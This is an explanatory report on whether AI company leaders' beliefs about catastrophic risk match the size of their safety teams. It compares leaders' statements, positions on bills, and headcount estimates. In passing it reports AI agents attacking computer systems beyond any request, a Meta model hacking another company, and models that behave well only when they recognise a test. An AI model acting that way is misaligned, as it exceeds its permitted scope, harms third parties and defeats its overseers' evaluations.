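# Leaders' beliefs about catastrophic AI risk and the size of AI companies' safety teams

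## The question and the companies involved

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of the people who run them have said that the technology could kill everyone, while others think the fear is exaggerated. All of them have to decide how many staff should work on making AI safe and how many on making it more powerful. The frightened leaders may hire more safety staff, but this is not certain, and if they do, the pattern has several possible explanations.

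The catastrophic risk that frightens some leaders is the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. People who worry about this usually describe one of two scenarios. Either somebody uses an AI system to do something terrible, such as designing a pathogen, or the system itself pursues aims that nobody intended and people can't correct it or switch it off. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot is a real harm but not a catastrophic risk in this sense, and a chief executive can take that harm very seriously and still think that rogue AI is science fiction.

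### Who runs the companies

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is openly worried about powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls its arrival a rite of passage for humanity and doubts that existing political and social systems are mature enough to handle it. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is led by Demis Hassabis and makes the Gemini models.

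In the first half of 2026 all three companies, or their heads, spoke in favour of being able to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, but none offered to go first. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), they would pause only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the index, in which outside experts grade AI companies.

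It is harder to say who "the leader" is at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, but Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, runs Meta's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang joined in June 2025 as Meta's first chief AI officer and still held the post in the autumn of 2026. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) traces the division to a single phone call between the two men, and reports that Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Dawn Song became vice-president of AI research that June (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* describes the goal as a superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every field) "that empowers everyone".

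Zuckerberg and Wang describe AI risk differently. In August 2026, days after a Meta model had hacked another company, Zuckerberg published a long essay that called concentration the biggest AI risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He told Axios that centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks that other people raise (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). That worry is real, but it is mostly separate from the worry that humans will lose control of AI, since a world in which one firm or government controls all the powerful AI is still under human control. In November, Wang wrote that people could hardly hope to stay in control of AI systems that improve themselves without any constraint, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). Someone could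 therefore label Meta "dismissive" by quoting Zuckerberg or "worried" by quoting Wang. For staffing, the opinion that matters is that of whoever sets the safety budget, and outsiders can't easily see who that is.

xAI has changed hands and names so often that older descriptions of it mislead. Elon Musk started it in 2023, and it makes the Grok models. It merged with X, the former Twitter, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then acquired it with plans to put data centres in orbit, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) recounts. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported the new name in July 2026, five months after the merger with SpaceX. In October Musk promised yet another, SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Musk is chief executive of SpaceX and so sits at the top. Below him, an organisation chart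 that The Information last updated in May 2026 has Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX senior vice-president, in charge of the AI unit. By then every co-founder except Musk had left.

Elon Musk has warned since at least 2014 that AI could end humanity, so it is wrong to describe him as dismissive of the risk. People often class xAI as dismissive anyway, presumably because of the company's conduct. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, gave it a failing grade and ranked it seventh of nine companies. (The Institute's evidence stops in early June 2026, and xAI, unlike the other four companies in this report, did not return its survey, so it may have a team that nobody outside knows about.) But inferring Musk's beliefs from xAI's staffing assumes the link in question. If a small safety team counted as proof that a leader was unworried, belief and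 staffing would match at every company by definition. If Musk is taken at his word, he is a worried leader with hardly any visible safety team, which makes xAI the hardest of the five companies to reconcile with the view that fear leads companies to hire safety staff.

Mistral, a French developer, is a clearer current case of dismissal. The Institute's reviewers wrote that its leadership "consistently downplays" the risk from the most advanced systems and sometimes dismisses it outright, and they ranked the company last. But the Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, so its reviewers may have a low threshold for "downplaying", and they had no survey response from Mistral either. Mistral is a much smaller business than Google or Meta, so if it employs few safety researchers, the reason could be its leaders' opinions or its budget.

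### Two kinds of safety work

"Safety" in a job title can mean at least two things, and the guess that leaders' fear of an AI catastrophe affects the size of their safety teams is much more plausible for one of them.

Technical safety research aims to make advanced AI controllable and understandable. In interpretability, for example, researchers try to work out what the billions of numbers in a trained AI model compute, since no programmer wrote them by hand. One hope is to catch a model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dispute that this would be enough, objecting that "detection is not prevention".

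Product safety work is meant to keep today's products from causing harm. For example, OpenAI looks for people who use its systems for malicious purposes, tries to stop them, and publishes regular reports on the results. The staff who do this need to know a lot about fraud and abuse, but they can do the work without an opinion on whether a future system might escape human control.

A company with hundreds of millions of users needs product safety staff whatever its chief executive thinks about extinction. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and a company facing such lawsuits will want people working on the problem. The number of product safety staff should therefore depend heavily on how many users a company has and how much legal trouble it is in. Technical safety research also has commercial uses, since customers want models that follow instructions,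 but much of it concerns systems that don't exist yet and harms that no customer has suffered. If a leader's private fears affect staffing, the effect should be clearest in technical safety research.

The line between the two is blurry. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" screen what users ask and what the model answers to block dangerous material. They are misuse filters on a current product, but the Future of Life Institute mentions them among the constructive attempts at existential safety, presumably because some of what they block could contribute to a catastrophe. A company can therefore change its count of technical safety researchers by reclassifying a team that works on such filters.

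Announcements also need careful reading, because a company can make safety upgrades even if nobody there studies how to control much stronger systems. For example, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) covered a September release that advertised improvements in safety.

### Five explanations

Suppose a careful count found larger safety teams at companies whose leaders worry about catastrophic AI risk. "Larger" could refer to safety headcount, the number of full-time staff whose main job is safety, or to safety share, which is that number divided by the total number of staff. Using safety share keeps big companies from looking better just because they employ more people.

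Cost alone probably wouldn't explain the pattern, at least among the richest developers. *Leading AI companies*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Three hundred safety researchers at an assumed $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, under one per cent of that. Computing power for their experiments could cost far more than their salaries, and there may not be three hundred good candidates to hire. Even so, a leader with a budget this large has some freedom to choose the team's size.

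At least five things could then explain a link between the leader's beliefs and the size of the team. More than one may apply to the same company, so evidence is useful when one explanation predicts it and the others don't.

1. Leaders who fear a catastrophe assign people to prevent it. The best evidence for this direct allocation would be a matter of timing: a leader becomes more worried, or a more worried person takes over for some unrelated reason, and the safety team grows afterwards, even in places where no outsider would notice.

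2. Companies staff safety teams to show regulators, customers and possible recruits that they are responsible. Headcount would then follow the audience, with new teams appearing before a legislative hearing or a sale of shares and shrinking once attention has moved elsewhere.

3. People and companies with similar views find each other, so that a company founded by worried people fills up with worried researchers without anyone at the top deciding how many there should be. Under this kind of selection, the views that researchers held before they were hired would predict which company they joined, even against better-paid offers, and a later change of mind by the chief executive would do little to the size of the team.

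4. Safety staff change what their leaders believe. This is reverse causation, and it runs in the opposite order: the team grows first, perhaps because a new law demands it, and the leader starts to sound more worried later, preferably while citing something that the team found.

5. Leaders voice whatever belief justifies what they are doing anyway. Rationalisation of this sort would show itself in a belief that shifts when the company's interests shift, although nobody has learned anything new about AI in the meantime.

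The second explanation, signalling, does not require anyone to be lying. Sincere leaders also want to be believed, and talk alone is weak evidence of sincerity. Their conditional support for a pause is an example, because promising to stop only if every serious rival does requires little sacrifice. Assigning scarce researchers to safety instead of the next product requires more. A safety team may therefore be what economists call a costly signal, an action that an insincere person would not find worthwhile. The strength of the signal depends on the cost, and three hundred salaries may not be much for a company that spends tens of billions on computing.

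Direct allocation and selection are the hardest to tell apart from outside, because in both cases a worried chief executive employs many worried researchers. The difference matters to anyone who wants more safety research done. If belief drives allocation, persuading a sceptical chief executive should create new safety jobs, but if selection is the main cause, the same researchers may just move between companies, leaving the industry's total roughly unchanged.

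Rationalisation can make leaders worried about AI as easily as it can make them calm. A leader who wants to build advanced AI can say that it is dangerous and that responsible people should therefore build it first, which is convenient for the head of a company that presents itself as responsible. A leader who doesn't want to pay for safety research can say that the danger is exaggerated. Zuckerberg's fear of centralization suits Meta's plan to give everyone access to AI, and Amodei's fear of powerful AI suits running a company known for caution. This doesn't show that either belief is insincere, since people also choose strategies to suit what they already believe. It would help to know whether the belief or the strategy came first.

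Musk's business may provide a small test of whether his warnings about AI are sincere or a rationalisation. SpaceX has been renting more data-centre capacity to other AI developers, including Anthropic and Google, while scaling back projects in its own AI division, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). A general slowdown could benefit a company that is behind in the race but hurt one that rents computers to the leaders. If Musk's warnings grow milder as the rental business grows, and no news about AI explains the change, that would be some evidence of rationalisation. If they stay just as strong despite the business interest, that would be some evidence of sincerity, and would make the missing safety team even harder to explain.

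## Finding out what AI company leaders believe

Outsiders can't observe what a chief executive privately thinks about AI risk. They can record his stated belief, which is what he says about the risk in public or in private, and they can try to infer a revealed belief from choices that require him to give something up. The size of the safety team is one such choice, but using it here would be circular because this report compares leaders' beliefs with team size. The remaining evidence is talk, signatures, private papers and positions on legislation, which differ a lot in how useful they are as evidence of belief.

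### Interviews and stated odds

Interviews are the most plentiful evidence but also the weakest, because a leader faces no penalty for a wrong forecast. People in AI often summarize their fears as p(doom), the probability that AI ends in disaster. Shontell (2026) reports a p(doom) of 10% to 20% for Musk and 10% to 25% for Amodei in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. Altman doesn't give a number. In September 2026 he called even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable, but said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026).

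The probabilities Amodei and Musk have given don't show that Amodei is more worried, partly because people attach such numbers to different events. In 2024 Musk spoke of a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Suppose someone gives AI a 20% chance of going bad over the next century and thinks a quarter of the bad outcomes would be extinctions. That person puts the chance of extinction at 5%, and is less worried about it than someone who puts it at 10% by 2030, although the first person's headline number is twice as large.

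The odds a leader gives also depend on what he assumes people will do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A leader might expect a 30% chance of catastrophe if companies are careless and 2% if they are careful, and think the two cases equally likely. He could honestly answer 30%, 2% or the average, 16%. He has a reason to quote 30% when he wants a new law and 2% when he is raising money.

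Numbers also change as people repeat them. The Future of Life Institute gives Amodei's figure as roughly 25%, while Shontell gives a range that tops out at 25%. Amodei is clearly more worried than Musk if the Institute's figure is right, but Shontell's range for him overlaps almost completely with Musk's estimate.

### Signatures

A signed statement is a little better than an interview as evidence of what a leader believes, because the signer accepts someone else's exact wording and can't easily disown it later. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed it, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people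 at every kind of task). The Future of Life Institute lists no signatures from Musk or the leaders of Meta or Mistral, although two of Musk's co-founders at xAI signed.

Two months earlier, the Institute had organised an open letter of its own, asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, but Amodei, Altman and Hassabis did not. A researcher who looked only at this pause letter would therefore call Musk the most worried of the four, even though he would seem the least worried from the extinction statement alone.

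Neither signing nor refusing clearly shows what a leader believed. Musk signed, but he started xAI the same year, so perhaps he wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. That may well have been his reason, but he gave it three years later, and it was convenient for a company training its own models.

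In October 2025 the Institute published a third statement, which demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. This asks far more of an AI company than the 2023 sentence did. The heads of the five companies were not among its prominent signatories. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, did sign, and yet the Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai a failing grade for its work on existential safety. (The Institute also counts endorsement of this statement as one of the indicators on which it grades companies, so its scores partly measure agreement with the Institute.)

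### Emails and testimony

Leaders' private emails are at least not written for the public. Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit laboratory into a business put years of them into the court record. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's progress was causing him extreme stress and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

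These emails are decent evidence that both men took the subject seriously before they had an AI product to sell. They are weaker evidence of how likely either man thought a catastrophe was. Altman was seeking financial backing from Musk, who had already called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, so Altman had reason to sound alarmed. Musk worried largely about who would control AI, rather than about AI escaping control. The emails are also a selection, because litigants choose which ones to put before a court.

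Leaders who testify under oath can be punished for lying, though a false forecast seems hard to prosecute. In spring 2026, Musk told jurors that AI "could kill us all" at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. He had an incentive to stress the danger, because the more dangerous the jury thought AI was, the worse OpenAI's conduct would look.

Former employees can also report what people say in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Coxon was attacking these companies, so he had little reason to exaggerate their leaders' sincerity. But his remark is about AI's builders in general, and a company's chief executive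 may be less worried than its researchers.

### Laws that would bind the speaker

Support for a law that would restrict the speaker's own company is the best of these kinds of evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, the kind Anthropic builds, in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wants the government to be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks.

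Most of the companies have also taken positions on specific bills. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, passed a year later, mostly requires them to disclose their safety practices. SB 315 is a 2026 Illinois bill. Companies have taken sides, too, on whether federal law should override state AI laws. The positions in the table come from the Future of Life Institute.

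| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | Federal override (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Objected, then cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | Warned against state rules |
| Meta | Lobbied against | No public position | Trade group opposed | Supported |
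| xAI | Musk supported | No public position | No public position | No public position |

Anthropic's row fits Amodei's warnings best, and Musk deserves some credit for supporting SB 1047, which most of the industry fought. But a company may oppose a bill because it is badly drafted, as Anthropic thought early versions of SB 1047 were, or support one because it already complies and its smaller rivals don't. A company's position can also differ from the views of the leader in question. Google opposed SB 1047 a year after Hassabis signed the extinction statement.

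The beliefs of OpenAI's leaders are even harder to infer because the evidence conflicts. Co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes, among other things, mandatory safety testing before release. But OpenAI says it doesn't fund such groups directly, and it endorsed SB 315 in 2026.

### Anthropic, Google and the call to slow down

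Amodei has the most continuous record. He dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. In 2023 he warned Congress that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two or three years. He dislikes what he calls doomerism and has compared some of its language to religion and science fiction. Still, he wrote in January 2026 that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

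In February 2026, however, Amodei's company, Anthropic, weakened its safety policy. It replaced binding commitments, including one about pausing development, with recommendations for the whole industry that it doesn't promise to follow alone. Someone who gives commitments more weight than essays would therefore give Amodei a lower rating for the first half of 2026.

On 12 September Amodei published the essay that divided the industry. He gave two reasons for wanting slower progress. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of better AI since about the summer. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet. He proposed first placing outside evaluators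 inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected the leaders' positions. Altman said that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use, opposed a coordinated slowdown. These statements came within about a week of Coxon's resignation, while lawmakers were calling for new rules, so leaders risked unusually little by agreeing with Amodei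 that weekend.

Hassabis had at least been saying similar things for years. In October 2023 he compared AI to climate change and said the world must not be as slow to respond to it. In 2025 he said it was unclear how controllable superintelligence would be, and he has called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". Legg has made similar statements and says that governments can and should regulate AI.

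Their superior, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, sounds quite different. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that the biggest risk could be missing out. At a summit in India a year later, the risks he discussed were unequal access to technology and changes to people's jobs. He has also praised recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, for what it could let people create. Amodei gives the same process as his first reason to slow down. A study that enters "Google DeepMind" as one worried company is recording Hassabis's beliefs, not Pichai's.

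### Meta and Mistral

Meta has the same problem with three people. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until November 2025, spent years arguing that fears of extinction were preposterous and that today's language models were nowhere near human intelligence. Zuckerberg was never that dismissive. He said in a 2024 interview that worrying about AI-assisted bioweapons made a lot of sense, but he treated deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical matter. He said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI.

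In September 2026 Zuckerberg's objection was about who should act. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he argued, so developers already have a strong incentive to get alignment right (Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026). CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) reports that he also named legal liability as an incentive. Later that month he said that companies could pause development over safety concerns, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

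None of this is a claim that AI is harmless. The argument works well for an assistant that books the wrong flight, since the annoyed customer switches to a competitor, but badly for a rare disaster that kills people who never used the product. Liability is little help if the damages exceed what the company is worth. Zuckerberg may think such disasters are too unlikely to plan around, or he may trust incentives more than Amodei does. Legal considerations may also affect what he says. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, points out that his reasons for refusing to coordinate match the argument that plaintiffs are making in an antitrust suit against four rivals.

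Alexandr Wang's stated views have been closer to Amodei's. Before he joined Meta in 2025, he wrote with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that superintelligence was a matter of national security and could help rogue actors engineer bioweapons. In early 2026 he discussed responsibility in more commercial terms, saying that people wouldn't trust Meta with a personal AI unless it behaved responsibly. By November he was warning about control again. It is unclear whether the difference reflects his employer or just the questions he was asked.

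Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has been more consistent. In 2024 he called the pursuit of AGI pseudo-religious and said the discussion of existential risk was ill defined and had little scientific support. In February 2026 he said warnings of extreme risk were often distraction tactics, and the larger near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote.

### Scoring Altman and Musk

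To compare leaders with safety teams, a researcher has to turn records like these into scores. A simple scheme scores four things from 0 to 3:

- **Severity:** the worst outcome the leader treats as realistic, from nothing serious (0) to extinction (3).
- **Probability:** from dismissal (0), through possible but unlikely (1) and substantial, say 5% to 50% (2), to more likely than not (3).
- **Urgency:** from no action needed (0), through action later (1) and precautions now (2), to slowing development now (3).
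- **Consistency:** from a full reversal (0), through large swings (1) and changes of emphasis (2), to the same message throughout (3).

Altman and Musk make a good trial because they have both talked about this for more than a decade.

Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be great companies (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*). In 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", signed the extinction statement and asked senators to license AI developers. But in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be disastrous for American leadership. In an essay that year, *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that living through superintelligence's arrival would feel "impressive but manageable". In February 2026 he suggested that people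 would probably need superintelligence to work out how to govern it.

Altman's tone changed again in July, when he said AI probably wouldn't kill everyone and declined to put a number on the risk (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). In September he named two ways AI could go very badly: humans losing control and a few people gaining too much control (Scribner, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, 2026). He also said it would be unwise for OpenAI to go public that year, given everything happening with safety. In October he called the chance that AI ends human civilisation "non-zero" (赵, *Altman深度访谈*).

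Musk has changed his message much less. He told senators in September 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero, and he gave his 10–20% figure in 2024. In 2025 he said that in the long term AI would be in charge, "to be totally frank, not humans". In the summer of 2026 he proposed that competitors get a week or two to test each other's new models. But he is wary of a joint oversight body through which the big companies could set the rules, according to 정 (2026), in *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*.

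Two careful coders could score the leaders' positions in autumn 2026 as follows. The coders are hypothetical, but each score has a basis in the record.

| | Altman, coder A | Altman, coder B | Musk, coder A | Musk, coder B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Probability | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Consistency | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The two coders agree on four scores out of eight, where two people scoring at random would agree on about two. Severity is easy to score. On Altman's probability, coder A goes by his words, "probably wouldn't" and "non-zero", while coder B thinks he must have more than a tiny risk in mind because he is putting off a share sale over safety. On Musk's urgency, coder A counts his endorsement of Amodei's essay as a call to slow down. Coder B gives little weight to the endorsement, which was three words on social media, and instead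 scores Musk's own proposal, which is only a precaution.

Consistency is the hardest thing to code. Coder A thinks Altman went from predicting the end of the world to calling the risk "manageable" and back again, while coder B thinks he has always predicted both marvels and disaster and was half joking in 2015. Coder A thinks Musk gave the same warning from 2014 to 2026, but coder B thinks he was inconsistent because he asked everyone to pause and started an AI company in the same year. Counting only what leaders say would settle the dispute over Musk in coder A's favour, but it would ignore the best-known fact about his position.

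These small disagreements are enough to reverse the ranking of Musk and Altman. Adding up the three scores other than consistency, which doesn't measure worry, makes Musk more worried by 8 to 7 according to coder A, and Altman more worried by the same margin according to coder B. With only five companies to compare, a study could get a different answer just by hiring a different coder. It would be safer to report the scores separately and claim only the large differences, such as the one between Amodei and Mensch.

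The scores also can't show why Altman's tone changed. The dates fit two explanations. He may have responded to evidence, since the agents in the incident that alarmed Amodei were OpenAI's. Or he may adjust what he says to suit his audience. He asked for licences when Congress was nervous about ChatGPT, opposed government approval when Washington had turned against regulation, and backed a slower pace when a resignation had frightened the public.

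### Are the warnings good for business?

Many critics think the public warnings are useless as evidence of what AI company leaders believe, because the companies profit from them. They say the warnings attract investors, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. They also accuse the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Compulsory testing, for example, costs a giant company little but could ruin a small competitor.

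The companies' circumstances make both accusations plausible. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American developers are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. According to Financial Times figures cited by 정, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, about twice as much. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, warns of regulatory capture by the large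 AI companies, and Mensch has said much the same.

In the October interview, Altman replied that some people do use the risk as an excuse to concentrate power, but that this doesn't make the risk unreal. He is right, but someone can still be insincere when warning about a real risk. The dates are better evidence of sincerity. Musk's warnings go back to 2014, Altman's to early 2015 and Amodei's work on AI risk to 2016, and none of them was selling an advanced AI model at the time. Marketing can't easily explain why they began to worry, though it might explain why they warn more loudly in some years than in others.

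The profit test also applies to leaders who aren't worried, since people can rationalise calm as well as alarm. Zuckerberg wants outside developers to build on Meta's AI, and strict rules might hinder them. Huang sells more chips when companies build faster, and Mensch runs a small company that could struggle to afford compliance.

A few statements go against the speaker's interest, which makes them more useful. Amodei asked for a government power that could one day block his own company's product. Zuckerberg conceded in 2024 that the worry about bioweapons made sense, which did not help Meta's case against regulation. Altman's postponed share sale might also count if safety was the real reason, though he said that OpenAI felt no pressure to go public. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that even a sincere chief executive shouldn't decide how fast the industry goes.

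## Counting the people who work on safety

The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies about the size of their safety teams for its 2026 index. The survey asked each company to name every team that works mainly on technical safety research, describe the team's work, and give the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers on it. Companies had to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research and count each person only once.

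None of the five companies gave a number. OpenAI named the leaders of two groups, Safety Systems and Alignment, and listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic wrote that it had multiple teams and linked to pages about four of them: alignment science, interpretability, safeguards, and a "frontier red team". Meta named two teams. Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank, and xAI did not return the survey. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+" technical staff in its Safety Center, but it described their work as immediate product safety, which is not what the question was about.

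These answers support few conclusions. OpenAI answered other questions at length, so it wasn't short of time. It may consider the size of its teams a commercial secret, have no agreed way of counting them, or dislike how the number would look. Anthropic and Meta, whose chief executives disagree about the danger, disclosed just as little.

A company's disclosures also depend on who will read them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its planned sale of shares, tells investors on its cover that the company's legal structure is consistent with its commitment to AI safety. After reading the filing closely, the blogger Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A company has a reason to make its safety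 work look cheap when it wants investors and extensive when it wants a good grade from the Institute.

### Piecing together a count

Without figures from the companies, an outsider can start with their team pages, which show that a team exists and sometimes who is on it. But companies don't always keep these pages up to date and have no obligation to list everyone.

Professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn cover more people, but job titles often don't show who works on safety. Many AI researchers have the title "member of technical staff", whether they work on interpretability or on making the next model better at coding. A search for "safety" misses the safety researchers among them and includes people in "trust and safety", who mostly deal with fraud and abusive content. The search can therefore undercount a company's technical safety researchers while overcounting its safety staff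 as a whole.

Another method is to collect the names on a company's safety papers. This finds people whatever their job titles, but it includes outside collaborators and colleagues who helped once. It also misses staff who build things and don't write papers, and they seem to have become more important at Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who heads the AGI safety and alignment team there, told the podcast host Wiblin in December 2025 that the team mostly knew what it wanted to do and that the hard part was getting it into Gemini. The model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly interfere with another requirement. Over the previous year or two, Shah's team had therefore needed more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. Counting authors could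 make such a team appear to shrink even as it grew.

The shift also makes the staff harder to classify. Suppose an engineer spends a year building a system that monitors Gemini for signs of deception. The work has the purpose of technical safety research, but day to day it looks more like product safety.

Insiders know who does what, so they can count safety staff without relying on job titles. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported one former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, which an outsider could not easily have worked out. But such an estimate depends on one person's memory and on that person's idea of who belonged to the group. Former employees are also freer to talk about a company than current ones, and more likely to be unhappy with it.

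### Two counts that disagree

The most detailed public count, from September 2025, covers the whole field of AI safety. It puts technical AI safety staff at about 620 full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one) across 68 active organisations. Anthropic has 40 of the 620, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. xAI is not on the list.

The estimate covers organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool, and draws on visits to their websites. For the large companies, one method was to judge the number of people involved from what the companies published about their safety research. The estimate includes only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. The results are informed guesses. All four companies' figures are multiples of five, and one research group outside the companies is listed twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

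Several readers objected to the numbers. One was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few people. The author accepted that the figures could be too low, because both companies had been growing fast and the method excludes anyone who works on safety only some of the time. An academic argued, and the author agreed, that the list counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that many others do the same research under a different name.

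Coverage was also uneven. A separate list of non-technical staff, who work on things like policy and governance, shows 10 people each at OpenAI and DeepMind but omits Anthropic, as another reader complained. Adding the two lists together puts Anthropic and DeepMind level at 40, but only because Anthropic's total excludes its non-technical staff.

The other main count is a "rough estimate" by Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, reports that she counts about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the workforce. The summary also mentions roughly 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but does not make clear whether these are Olson's figures. According to Mentat, Olson does not disclose her method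 or define a safety role, so the total could include anything from alignment research to content moderation and policy.

| Company | September 2025 estimate, technical safety only | March 2026 count by Olson, as reported by Mentat | Number given in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | About 170 together with Google DeepMind | None |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | About 170 together with Anthropic | None |
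| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 | None |
| Meta | 5 | Not covered | None |
| xAI | Not listed | 2 or 3 | No survey returned |

The 170 in the table is the number left for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together after subtracting 200 people at OpenAI and 3 at xAI from Olson's total of 373, assuming the 200 does belong to that total. Anthropic would then have fewer safety staff than OpenAI even if DeepMind had none. Yet in the 2025 estimate, Anthropic has nearly three times as many as OpenAI.

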